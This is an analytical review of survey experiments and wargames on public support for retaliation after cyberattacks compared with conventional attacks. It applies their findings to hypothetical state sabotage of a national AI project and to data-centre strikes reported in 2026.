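| What the team read | Nuclear alert in the milder crisis | Nuclear use in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
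| It had the cyber weapon, the neighbour didn't | 41% | 21% |
| Both had the cyber weapon | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbour had the cyber weapon, it didn't | 28% | 0% |
| Neither had the cyber weapon | 28% | 0% |

In the game, teams that thought hackers might disable their nuclear weapons were more cautious, partly because they doubted that the weapons would work. Many scholars had feared that a state in this position would launch early. The teams with the cyber weapon took more risks. But the evidence on nuclear use is thin, because 21% is only about six teams and 11% about three.

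Players often said that they used the cyber weapon because it was a "less escalatory option". Members of the public hold a similar belief about cyberattacks, but the players were using the weapon against the system that controls a neighbouring rival's nuclear weapons. Of the 43 teams that described a plan to destroy or disable the rival's arsenal in the severe crisis, 20 relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with other forces, and only 4 planned to use other forces without it. In this setting, the belief that cyberattacks are mild could make war more likely.

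In the milder crisis, 45% of teams used the cyber weapon when only their side had it. In the YouGov survey, just 42 of about 1,500 people with cyber options recommended attacking the rival's nuclear command system. The choices differed, since survey respondents picked this attack as a form of escalation, while a team could add it to a mostly defensive plan. Still, it would have been a mistake to predict from the public's answers that hardly any cabinet would consider such an attack.

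### Losing a drone or losing a crew

To compare surveys with wargames properly, researchers need to use both to study the same question. Lin-Greenberg used both to study responses to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. For the wargame, he divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. All of them read that Katunia, an invented country, had shot down the aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams were told it was a Predator drone, and three were told it was a plane whose four crew members had died. Each team had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

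All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the kind of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that all three strike recommendations came from the teams that lost a crew. With so few teams, the true rates are very uncertain, and strike recommendations after a drone loss could be fairly common in a larger set of games.

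Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey. They chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued or captured. The wargame could not have shown this because its crews always died.

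The games also captured players' reasons, which a multiple-choice survey could not. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one asked where to "bury the survivors". But they worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected about looking weak if they did nothing. So several teams chose a visible but bloodless response, such as flying fighter escorts or raising the alert level. The teams that lost a crew also discussed escalation, and looked for targets that would limit Katunian deaths.

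The game and the survey agreed, so the method made little difference for military people. This doesn't show that the public responds as officers do, because the survey also used officers. The game also resembled the survey in that Katunia never responded, so players were in effect discussing a survey question as a group for half an hour.

### When the effect shrinks in play

Reddie and Goldblum studied whether people are more likely to use nuclear weapons when they also have less destructive ones. In their online game, SIGNAL, three players competed over five rounds for resources, infrastructure and territory. Two of the players had nuclear weapons. In 209 games these two had only large ones, and in 216 they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

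The researchers also surveyed 208 people about a scenario in which a rival planned a military base nearby, an unknown attacker carried out a cyberattack, and then a nuclear threat arose. Respondents advised their leader at each stage, and the researchers randomly varied the weapons available.

Reddie and Goldblum reported their results as changes in odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The percentages below are calculated from their estimates.

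| | Only large nuclear weapons | Smaller ones as well | Change in odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: respondent recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% | × 3.7 (2.1 to 6.6) |
| Game: a player used a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% | × 1.0 (0.7 to 1.6) |
| Game without its last round | 61% | 66% | × 1.2 (0.8 to 1.8) |

The article's text gives the survey effect as a threefold rise in odds, slightly less than the figure in its table. The third row leaves out the last round because players knew nobody could retaliate after it. Without that round, the effect is larger but still far smaller than in the survey, and chance could explain it.

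Part of the survey effect probably came from the length of the list, which also affected the count of escalation among the cadets. People with smaller weapons could choose as many responses as they liked from a list with three nuclear options instead of one. If they had ticked each nuclear option as often as the other group ticked its only one, about 70% would have ticked at least one. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only first-ranked responses, nuclear use rose from about 9% without the smaller weapons to 15% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

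Players in the game had a longer list too, but they had to give up one of their limited tokens to prepare an attack, and their opponents could retaliate. These constraints are a plausible reason for the smaller effect in the game. Inattention among survey respondents is a less likely explanation. When Schneider and colleagues gave players and survey respondents the same scenario, 97.5% of players answered questions about it correctly, against 73% of survey respondents. But misreading a scenario usually makes its effects look smaller, and the effect in the SIGNAL survey was large.

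The SIGNAL game is not necessarily the better guide to what governments would do. Its players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of games, but only 9% of teams in the cyber-nuclear game did so even in the severe crisis, and no state has done so in war since 1945. Many SIGNAL players came from Mechanical Turk or a university laboratory, and they were trying to win points. The absence of an effect may therefore reflect the behavior of people who had already accepted nuclear weapons as part of a game.

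The two comparisons suggest that a survey result is more likely to hold in a wargame when players are asked for the same kind of advice as survey respondents, and more likely to shrink when players bear the consequences of their choices. But two comparisons are too few to establish a rule, especially since they involve different weapons and different people.

### From a percentage to a decision

Even if officials held the same views as the public, the share of the public that favours retaliation would not equal the probability that a government retaliates. Governments decide through one leader or in groups, and group decisions can turn modest differences in individual support into large ones. Suppose a cabinet of five decides by majority, and its members are as likely to favour airstrikes as the people in Kreps and Schneider's survey. After a cyberattack that killed thousands, each member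 has a 42% chance of favouring airstrikes, and the chance that at least three do is about 35%. After an equivalent conventional attack, each has a 55% chance, and the chance of a majority is about 59%. The 13-point gap in individual support becomes a 24-point gap in the chance that the cabinet chooses airstrikes.

If all five cabinet members had to agree, the chances of bombing would be only about 1% and 5%. In practice, ministers persuade one another and a president can overrule them. In the cyber-nuclear game, one player who had wanted to use nuclear weapons reported that his team had "overruled and impeached" him. How a government makes decisions can therefore matter as much as its members' opinions.

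It is also hard to check a forecast against real events. In late 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and, a month later, a crewed Russian jet. Lin-Greenberg writes that Russia ignored the loss of the drone but answered the loss of the jet with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The Atlantic Council says Russia answered the loss of the jet with cyberattacks and economic threats, "not military force". Both accounts can be right if strikes on Turkey's partners don't count as strikes on Turkey. But if a poll had found that most Russians wanted military retaliation, its forecast would have been right by the first account and wrong by the second.

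No cyberattack has killed thousands of people, so there are no real cases to check the survey results against. The public surveys give a reasonable basis for expecting governments to use force less readily after malware than after bombs, if the evidence about the attacker is equally good. They also show which responses a leader would find easiest to defend to voters, but they don't justify a numerical forecast, such as a 42% chance that a government will order airstrikes.

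## Why the experiments disagree

A forecast based on these surveys would depend on which one the forecaster had read. If malware wrecked a power plant, a forecaster relying on Kreps and Schneider would expect fewer calls for airstrikes than after a bombing. One relying on Hedgecock and Sukin would first ask how quickly investigators had identified the culprit and how sure they were.

| Study | Respondents | What varied | Outcome measure | Result |
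|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Das | 2,000 Americans | Target and deaths, scale, certainty, party agreement (all cyberattacks) | Support for each of four responses | Deaths add 32 points to support for airstrikes and nothing to support for sanctions |
| Kreps and Schneider | Almost 1,100 Americans | Means and effect | Support for airstrikes | 42% after a cyberattack that killed thousands, 55% after a conventional one |
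| Shandler and colleagues | 2,028 Americans, Britons and Israelis | Means and deaths | Average rating of four kinds of strike, from 1 to 6 | Cyber means lower support by 0.19, absence of deaths by 0.21 |
| Leal and Musgrave | Americans | Deaths, losses, attacker, motive, target (all cyberattacks) | Severity of preferred response | Preference for replying in kind, harsher replies as harm grows |
| Hedgecock and Sukin | Members of the public | Means, effects, certainty, timing | Support for retaliation | Covertness matters most, no evidence that scale matters |
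| Jardine and colleagues | 2,025 Americans | Certainty, suspect, form of retaliation, risk of escalation (all cyberattacks) | Whether to retaliate, and against whom | Support falls with certainty, threshold near 60% |
| Bloch and McManus | 954, 477 and 492 Americans | Claim or denial, in three experiments | Index of four responses, from 0 to 100 | Denial lowers the index by 14, 20 and 3 points |
| Pischedda and Cheon | 854 US residents | Claim or denial | Support for an airstrike and for war | No significant difference |
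| Williamson | Americans in three surveys | Whether a state used a proxy | Blame and support for several responses | Less blame, no change in support for forceful responses |
| Sukin and Hedgecock | 735 West Point cadets | Means and type of attacker | One preferred response, compared with the attack | Escalation after 41% of cyberattacks and 5% of physical attacks, but milder retaliation after deniable ones |

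The experiments disagree about whether the means of attack affects support for retaliation once people know how covert the attack was. They also disagree about damage. Kreps and Das found that deaths had a large effect, but Hedgecock and Sukin detected no effect of scale. Finally, deniable attacks led to weaker demands for retaliation in some experiments but to more escalation among the cadets.

Chance explains part of the disagreement, because several of the surveys were too small to tell a modest effect from none. Respondents also assume details that a scenario doesn't state, and researchers asked different questions in different surveys.

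### What else a reader learns from one word

Suppose a survey tells half its respondents that a foreign country is a democracy and the other half that it isn't, then asks whether the United States should attack it. The researcher wants to know how democracy affects support for war. But people who read "democracy" may also picture a rich European ally and oppose the attack for that reason.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, state the assumption that rules this out. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if each respondent would hold the same beliefs about the background after reading either one. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because people make inferences about the background as they read. If the assumption fails, the measured effect may be larger or smaller than the effect the researcher cares about, or have the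 opposite sign.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the democracy example on 3,080 Mechanical Turk workers in July 2015. Respondents read about a country that was building nuclear weapons, then answered questions on ten background features, including its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, to discourage people from treating its features as results of its current government. In the plain version of the scenario, the people who had read "democracy" gave different answers from the others on all ten features. Telling respondents that the situation was general and did not concern a real country made no difference.

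In another of their examples, Americans read about a dispute with China in the East China Sea, and some also read that China had shot down a US military plane. Those who read about the shooting saw more hostile intent in China's military. Their wish to retaliate could therefore come from the lost plane or from their belief that China's military was more hostile.

The word "cyber" probably works in a similar way, by changing what people believe about the attacker's identity, intentions and the harm done. The measured cyber discount is then the direct effect of the method plus the effects that run through these beliefs:

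discount = *m* + (*c*₁ − *p*₁)*w*₁ + (*c*₂ − *p*₂)*w*₂ + …

*m* is the direct effect, *c* and *p* are the shares of people who hold a given belief after reading about a cyberattack and a physical attack, respectively, and *w* is the number of points the belief adds to support for airstrikes. The formula assumes the effects add together, and all the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that 40% of people who read about a malware attack think the government knows who did it, compared with 90% of those who read about a bombing, and that this belief raises support for retaliation by 12 points. This difference in belief makes support 6 points lower after the malware attack. If 50% and 80% think the attacker meant to kill, and this belief raises support by 10 points, the gap grows by 3 points. If 70% and 90% accept that the damage is as bad as described, and this belief raises support by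 5 points, the gap grows by 1 more. If the use of malware also lowers support directly by 3 points, the total discount is 13 points, the size that Kreps and Schneider reported. Now suppose that other researchers survey the same public with more detailed scenarios.

| What the scenario states | Doubt about the attacker | Intent | Harm | Direct effect | Measured discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
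| Method and number of deaths | −6 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −13 |
| The same, and that the attacker's identity is certain | 0 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −7 |
| The same, and that the attacker meant to kill and inspectors confirmed the damage | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

These researchers would publish three different discounts, and readers might mistake the differences for a disagreement about public opinion. The channels can also offset each other. If people thought malware was more likely than a bomb to strike again, that belief could raise support for retaliation by several points and hide a real direct effect.

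### Which discount a survey should measure

The bottom row isn't necessarily the right answer. Dafoe and colleagues define background features as those that the factor under study doesn't affect in the real world. If the factor is a country's form of government, for example, its continent is a background feature. Doubt about who attacked is different, because an attacker may choose malware in order to create that doubt. A researcher who asks what a state gains by using malware instead of bombs should therefore count the doubt as part of the effect, while one who asks whether people object less to malware itself should hold the doubt fixed.

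Much of the conflict over means may therefore come from treating the whole gain and the direct effect as the same thing. Kreps and Schneider's 13 points estimate the whole gain, provided that their respondents imagined about as much doubt as a real case would involve. Hedgecock and Sukin came closer to the direct effect, so both results could be true of the same public.

A new survey could test whether covertness explains most of the discount. Each respondent would read one of four versions of a deadly attack, carried out with malware or bombs, with the attacker's identity either left open or stated as certain. If covertness is the main cause, the discount should fall from about 13 points to perhaps 4 when the attacker's identity is stated as certain. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, researchers would need about 970 people per version, or 3,900 in all, more than three times as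 many as Kreps and Schneider recruited. They should also ask respondents how sure they were of the attacker's identity, because some may doubt it even when it is stated as certain.

### Why more detail only partly helps

Dafoe and colleagues found that adding details to the democracy scenario reduced differences in belief about those details but rarely removed them, and did little to reduce differences about anything the text left out. In the invented example, a statement about the attacker might remove only two-thirds of the doubt, which would leave a discount of 9 points instead of 7. In another of their experiments, naming a real country, Iran, also reduced the differences only partly. The cadet and tanker experiments named Iran too, so their respondents could still have assumed different background facts.

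A conjoint experiment specifies many details at once, but some of the combinations may be hard to believe. For example, respondents may struggle to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands when the perpetrator is publicly known within an hour.

Specifying a detail can introduce bias, particularly when the detail is a consequence of the thing being studied. This is a risk for every experiment that equalises deaths. It is harder to kill people with malware than with a bomb, so a reader told that malware killed thousands may infer that the attacker was unusually skilled and determined, and may want more retaliation than after a bombing with the same death toll. If many people reason this way, deadly scenarios understate the discount for cyberattacks, which may partly explain why the railway experiment found so little difference between the lethal attacks.

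Dafoe and colleagues prefer an "embedded natural experiment", in which chance decides the feature under study inside the story. In their democracy version, an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. The bullet either hits his shoulder and the democracy survives, or hits his head and the army takes over. Because luck made the difference, readers have little reason to imagine two different kinds of country, and the two groups' background beliefs were much closer together. In the East China Sea version, the planes either collided during dangerous flying or just missed, which evened out beliefs about China's intent.

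Someone could write a similar story about a power plant. Agents of a foreign state plant both malware and explosives, each able to destroy the turbines. An electrical fault happens to disable the explosives in one version and the malware in the other. Investigators catch the agents the same day. The attacker, intent and evidence would be identical in both versions. But the result would apply only to attackers who were ready to use explosives anyway, and that readiness might itself erase the leniency people show toward malware. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this narrowness as a limit of the method.

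Correcting the beliefs may not change the conclusion. In the democracy experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy in every design, and the estimated difference was slightly larger in the version with the shooting. The cyber discount might remain too, but only a survey that measures the beliefs could show whether it does.

### How the question changes the result

Even respondents with identical opinions can appear to disagree if researchers ask them different questions. Suppose that after a minor cyberattack, 15% of people want no response, 50% prefer sanctions, 20% prefer a cyber strike and 15% prefer airstrikes. After a deadly one, the shares are 8%, 27%, 25% and 40%. Everyone also accepts any response milder than the one they prefer. (These figures are invented.)

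| What the researcher counts | Minor attack | Deadly attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for any retaliation | 85% | 92% | +7 |
| Average support for sanctions, cyber strikes and airstrikes | 45% | 66% | +21 |
| Sanctions as the single preferred response | 50% | 27% | −23 |
| Airstrikes as the single preferred response | 15% | 40% | +25 |

A researcher who asked only about "any retaliation" would probably find no significant effect of damage. Because 85% of people already want some response to the minor attack, greater damage raises support by only 7 points, and with 120 people in each group the margin of error would be about 8 points. With the same 240 people, a question about airstrikes would show a large effect. If Hedgecock and Sukin's respondents were like those in the top row, their result on scale is easier to reconcile with the effect of deaths that Kreps and Das found for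 airstrikes.

Asking people to choose one response can also hide growing support for an option. In the table, sanctions lose 23 points as a first choice although the share of people who would accept them has risen. The difference in question format probably explains much of why sanctions had more support in the survey by Kreps and Das, which asked about each response separately, than in the SolarWinds poll published by The National Interest, which asked for one preferred response. The two surveys also asked about different events.

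If escalation is measured relative to the first attack, the same response can count as escalation in one case and not in another, a problem that also affected the cadet study. The 40% who prefer airstrikes here would count as escalating after malware but not after an airstrike. Researchers also disagree about how to rank responses. The strategist Herman Kahn put economic measures on the second rung of his 44-rung escalation ladder, whereas Sukin and Hedgecock counted every sanction as a step down.

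### Opposite predictions from the same features

The disagreement over deniable attacks starts in the theory, before any experiment. According to Sukin and Hedgecock's review, scholars who expect escalation and those who expect restraint often both start from the fact that cyber operations are new and hard to understand. Some argue that officials who don't understand a weapon will assume the worst and act decisively to regain control, while others argue that they will hesitate.

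It is also hard to tell which side the evidence supports. Sukin and Hedgecock count Williamson's experiments as evidence for escalation because Americans wanted no less force when a government had used a proxy. But they wanted no more force either, so the experiments don't show that proxies make escalation more likely. Sukin and Hedgecock also cite Leal and Musgrave as evidence for escalation, but people in that study reacted less strongly to hackers who seemed to act alone, which supports the other side.

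"Deniable" also covers several things that researchers have varied separately. Israel stayed silent for more than a decade about its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear facility, and the United States at first denied the Bay of Pigs invasion. Both cases differ from an anonymous piece of malware. A finding that doubt about who was responsible lowers support for retaliation therefore doesn't contradict a finding that using a proxy leaves support for force unchanged. The tanker and NATO experiments conflict more directly, because both compared a denial with a claim of responsibility.

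### Equal distress and unequal support

People might want less retaliation after cyberattacks because such attacks upset them less. In *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation*, Shandler, Gross and Canetti (2023) tested whether cyberattacks are less upsetting. Their internal meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments from eight of their own studies, conducted between 2015 and 2021 in the United States, Britain and Israel. The sample sizes listed for the eight studies add up to the 6,020 respondents given in the abstract, although the discussion gives 6,477.

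In each experiment, some people saw a cyberattack and others saw a conventional attack with the same outcome. Most experiments used news clips about attacks on infrastructure such as railways and water systems, and one used a virtual-reality attack on a railway. The researchers pooled answers about anxiety, anger and perceived threat into a measure of distress. They included unpublished studies so that selective publication of striking results would not distort the average.

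| Comparison | Experiments pooled | Difference in distress, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack against conventional attack | 16 | −0.07 | −0.14 to 0.00 |
| Cyberattack against no attack | 14 | +0.70 | +0.39 to +1.00 |

A difference of 0.70 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person who saw a cyberattack would be more distressed than one who saw no attack about 69% of the time. A randomly chosen person who saw a conventional attack would be more distressed than one who saw a cyberattack only about 52% of the time.

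Shandler and colleagues "confidently conclude that the overall effect is zero". But the interval only just reaches zero, so the better reading is that people feel slightly less distress after cyberattacks. The interval is narrow enough to rule out a sizeable gap, whereas the railway experiment's comparison between lethal attacks could not rule one out.

The meta-analysis did not pool support for retaliation, so it can't confirm or refute the cyber discount. It does make weaker distress a less likely explanation, since distress can't account for much of the discount if cyberattacks upset people nearly as much as bombings. Doubt about the attacker, fear of escalation or a sense of proportion become more plausible. The researchers also argue that distress leads directly to public demands for a military response. Their own railway experiment fits this poorly, because people who had seen a cyber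 clip were angrier but wanted less retaliation than those who had seen nothing.

Pooling also can't remove errors that the experiments have in common. Shandler and colleagues acknowledge that combining experiments from one laboratory that all use the same scales can magnify a researcher's mistake. The clips may have shared a flaw in what they led viewers to assume, and 18 repetitions would then make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. The papers on the railway clips and on the preference for cyber strikes may also have analysed many of the same answers. The meta-analysis strengthens this suspicion because it counts only 734 people for the second paper, which reported 2,585.

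A replication by a different team with newly written scenarios would be more informative than further pooling. Even a partial repetition can reveal a lot, as when Bloch and McManus reran their own tanker scenario with stronger evidence and most of the effect disappeared.

### Limits that all the designs share

Everyone in a survey experiment reads the scenario, but many people miss real news. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics at about the same time. Information in the surveys raised people's knowledge and changed their attitudes, but two real announcements had a discernible effect only among people exposed to them.

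Survey experiments give every respondent the details of an attack, but many people would miss those details in the news. This probably matters less for deaths than for details such as the quality of the evidence, because everyone would hear about a cyberattack that killed thousands. Only about half of Americans had seen much news about the SolarWinds hack when pollsters asked. If an official statement of certainty adds 10 points to support among those who hear it, and half the country does, it adds about 5 points overall. The effect of a denial by the attacker would shrink in the same way. The experiments may therefore overstate how much governments can change opinion by releasing evidence.

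Most of the respondents were American, and many came from online panels. The railway experiment showed that nationality can affect both the level of support and the gap between cyber and conventional attacks. Jensen and Valeriano's survey included Russians, but it tested the effect of having cyber options available, not the discount. People in an authoritarian state might respond differently to a government's claim about who attacked, because they have different reasons to believe or doubt it.

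The surveys also stop after one response. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that escalation is reciprocal and that they study only one decision within it. This limit matters especially when interpreting the public's leniency toward cyberattacks. If the United States answers malware with a cyberattack and the other side then fires missiles, the next decision is about a missile attack, not a cyberattack whose source is uncertain. Leniency at the start of a crisis is weak evidence that the public would accept restraint by the third or fourth exchange.

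Finally, survey respondents answer within minutes and face no consequences. Governments often decide after days or weeks, when anger may have faded, and an airstrike can lead to dead pilots, higher fuel prices or an attack at home. Nobody knows how these consequences would affect the cyber discount. They might lower support for airstrikes by the same amount whatever the first attack was, which would leave the discount unchanged. But if people who want to bomb after a cyberattack hold that view less firmly than people who want to bomb after a bombing, the first casualties would reduce support more in the cyber case, and the real discount would be larger than the surveys show.

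## What the results imply for sabotage of a national AI project

Suppose a rival state sabotages a US government-backed project to build the world's most capable AI system. Malware, arson or a missile strike might each set the project back by six months. The survey experiments suggest that Americans would want less retaliation for hidden malware than for an open missile strike. It is much less certain that the method itself would explain the difference, and no published experiment seems to have used an AI project as the target.

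### The threat of sabotage and the fear of retaliation

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to it, using anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on the data centres that house the computers used to train and run AI systems. A state that expects sabotage may decide not to race to build superintelligence. They called this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

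*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME, says that a rival's destabilizing AI project "will provoke retaliation", meaning sabotage in response to the building of an AI system. The people whose project was sabotaged would presumably see the sabotage as the first attack and their own response as the retaliation.

One of the main points in dispute is how severe the retaliation would be. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* lists the risk of massive retaliation among the political objections to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Even if China used only malware, its leaders might accept American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States could exploit this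 fear by committing in advance to massive retaliation, though they call that a risky strategy.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A state disrupts a rival's project as soon as it sees the project as an imminent threat, and the prospect of disruption can deter the builder regardless of who would carry it out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also distinguishes MAIM from MAD in this way. But this reply addresses only what restrains the state building the AI, and the saboteur must still consider how that state will respond.

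Public opinion is one influence on whether a victim of sabotage retaliates. Kreps and Schneider concluded from their survey that Americans would not answer a cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so public pressure gives little reason to expect one, although a president could order one without that pressure. Factors that lower public demand for retaliation, such as doubt about who attacked, would make sabotage safer for the saboteur and threats of sabotage more believable.

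Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use escalating interventions to communicate their discomfort with a rival's project, but a hidden attack can't do that if the victim doesn't know who carried it out. The saboteur could admit the attack privately to the rival's leaders and deny it in public. The leaders would then get the message, and the public would still have some doubt about who was responsible unless the leaders published the admission.

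The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence, and they expect states to have little difficulty justifying it at home. They may be right about the saboteur's public, but the victim's public may be harder to persuade. The World reports that Leal and Musgrave's respondents cared less about the reason given for an attack than about the attack itself. Self-defence against superintelligence may be a more persuasive reason than the ones Leal and Musgrave tested, but nobody has shown that it is.

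### Four ways to stop the same project

The four cases below assume that China is the suspect and that the project loses six months each time.

| Case | Method | What the public learns about the attacker | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware ruins a training run | Cyber | Accusation five months later, which China denies | None |
| Arson at a data centre | Physical | Fire reported at once, nobody claims it | None |
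| Hackers shut down the cooling | Cyber | Evidence against China within a day | Six technicians |
| Missile hits the data centre | Physical | China announces the strike | Several staff |

The cases differ in several ways at once, as real attacks would. Comparing the malware with the missile therefore shows what a saboteur might gain by choosing malware, but not how much the public cares about the method itself.

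A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which an AI system learns from data. If malware corrupted one, the engineers might blame a bug, much as the Iranians blamed faulty parts while Stuxnet was breaking their centrifuges. Almost every relevant finding suggests that the public would react mildly. Hedgecock and Sukin found that doubt and late discovery lower support for retaliation, and Bloch and McManus found that denial lowers it considerably when the evidence is thin. The attack would also kill nobody and use malware, so one can be fairly confident that it would draw a weaker demand for retaliation than the other three.

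The size of the reduction in public demand for retaliation is much harder to estimate, because the effects overlap. Denial works partly by creating doubt, and doubt may also explain much of why support for retaliation is lower after cyberattacks than after physical ones. Adding the published effects together would count the same doubt several times. Demand also need not be low in absolute terms, since 40–50% of Americans wanted an offensive response to the SolarWinds hack.

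Disagreement among American leaders could weaken the reaction further. In Kreps and Das's experiment, agreement between the parties about the attacker raised support for several responses. They recall that in 2016, President Obama and the Republican senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham called for aggressive measures against Russia, while Donald Trump, then president-elect, suggested that Russia's role was unclear and retaliation inappropriate. If the sabotage had looked like a software fault and happened five months earlier, politicians who doubted the accusation could easily say so.

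The arson is the most useful case for separating the effect of method from that of covertness, because people who cared mainly about method would react to the fire much as they would to the missile. Hedgecock and Sukin's results suggest that doubt would restrain people after a physical attack too, so their reaction to the fire should be closer to their reaction to the malware. It might be somewhat stronger because the public would hear of the fire at once. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, since it rests mainly on one experiment.

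Many Americans might quickly blame China for an unclaimed fire at a data centre. Pischedda and colleagues found that people whose own country had been attacked were readier than onlookers to blame the obvious suspect without a claim of responsibility. But there would also be plausible domestic suspects. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, at a time of protests in dozens of states. Hardly any of these people would consider arson, but investigators would have to rule out a local attacker and an electrical fault before the public could be sure that a foreign state was responsible.

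Attackers can also disable a data centre by damaging its power distribution or cooling equipment, even if its servers remain intact, according to *Decoded*, a Mint article about strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists interference with a data centre's power supply among the ways to sabotage a rival's project. In the cooling case, the shutdown starts a fire that kills six technicians.

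The deaths would raise support for force. This prediction has the best evidence, because Kreps and Das, Shandler and colleagues, and Leal and Musgrave all found such an effect. The increase would probably be modest, because six deaths are much closer to the toll in the railway experiment than to the toll in the nuclear meltdowns. Shandler and colleagues claimed that deaths remove the cyber discount, but that remains doubtful. The deaths might still change the kind of response people want, because the preference for cyber strikes over missiles disappeared among people who had seen a deadly cyberattack.

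The effect could be even smaller if people saw the technicians' deaths as accidental, since an attacker that only wanted to stop the computers could plausibly regret them.

Almost every feature of the acknowledged missile strike suggests that the public would strongly demand retaliation. People know who attacked, learn of it the same day and see that others have died, and an airstrike in reply would answer physical force with physical force. Kreps and Schneider found more support for airstrikes after a deadly conventional attack than after an equally deadly cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney also observe that people regard AI training as a normal activity and missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale".

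Americans would therefore almost certainly demand stronger retaliation for the missile than for the malware. It is less certain that they would demand more for the missile than for the deadly cooling attack, and they might demand no more if the missile hit an empty building. In the railway experiment, the non-lethal conventional attack and the lethal cyberattack scored almost the same. It is even harder to predict how many Americans would support bombing China, since fear of a nuclear power could hold them back in all four cases. The World quotes Leal and Musgrave's warning that the public "supports escalation only conditionally".

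### The attacks on data centres in 2026

Some strikes on data centres have been openly acknowledged, but all of them involved countries already at war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes the strikes as a response to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The strikes also cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage.

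Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps openly claimed responsibility and accused the centres of supporting enemy intelligence activities, according to The News' *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. It also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region as targets, including sites of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. UDN's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*, a Taiwanese report based on CNN's coverage, counts at least five data centres that Iran and the United States had attacked in and around the Gulf. One was Amazon's Bahrain site, which Iran hit a second time with missiles.

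These strikes would be a good test of the missile case if we knew what response Americans wanted, but the press reports give no figures on this. The United States was already fighting Iran, so we can't tell whether any later American strike was a reply to the damage at Amazon. The experts cited by The News called for protection rather than retaliation, suggesting that governments classify data centres as critical infrastructure and defend them with missile systems.

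The war between Russia and Ukraine offers a clearer example of retaliation. A Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv on 23 September 2026. In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, and then one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Mint reports that the Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with advanced American chips and that Ukraine struck in retaliation for attacks on its own facilities. An unnamed senior official told reporters that the Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game, according to an Armenian article on mitk.am, *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026).

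This is close to an in-kind response, which Leal and Musgrave's respondents and the West Point cadets tended to prefer, but the similarity is weak evidence that the preference caused the strikes. The two countries had been bombing each other's infrastructure for years, and Ukraine had a military reason to hit computers that supported Russian planning and communications. After the Kaluga strike, Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the drones were aiming at the data centre.

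A data centre's military role could also affect how people judge an attack on it. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told mitk.am that a data centre counts as a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. One that stores military intelligence or runs military AI could qualify. A state-backed project to build superintelligence might qualify far more easily than a bank's servers. But most people would probably not know the rule, and an attacker would claim that its target qualified whether or not it did.

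It is doubtful how far any of this applies to a rival that sabotages an AI project in peacetime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that historical examples of sabotage have mostly come from wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. People whose country is already at war have less reason to fear that retaliating will start one. The Gulf and Russian strikes may therefore make a missile strike in peacetime look less provocative than it would be. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* reports that Doug Madory, an analyst at the security company Infoblox, described 2026 as the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centres became commonplace. If such strikes continue, they may become less shocking even in countries at peace.

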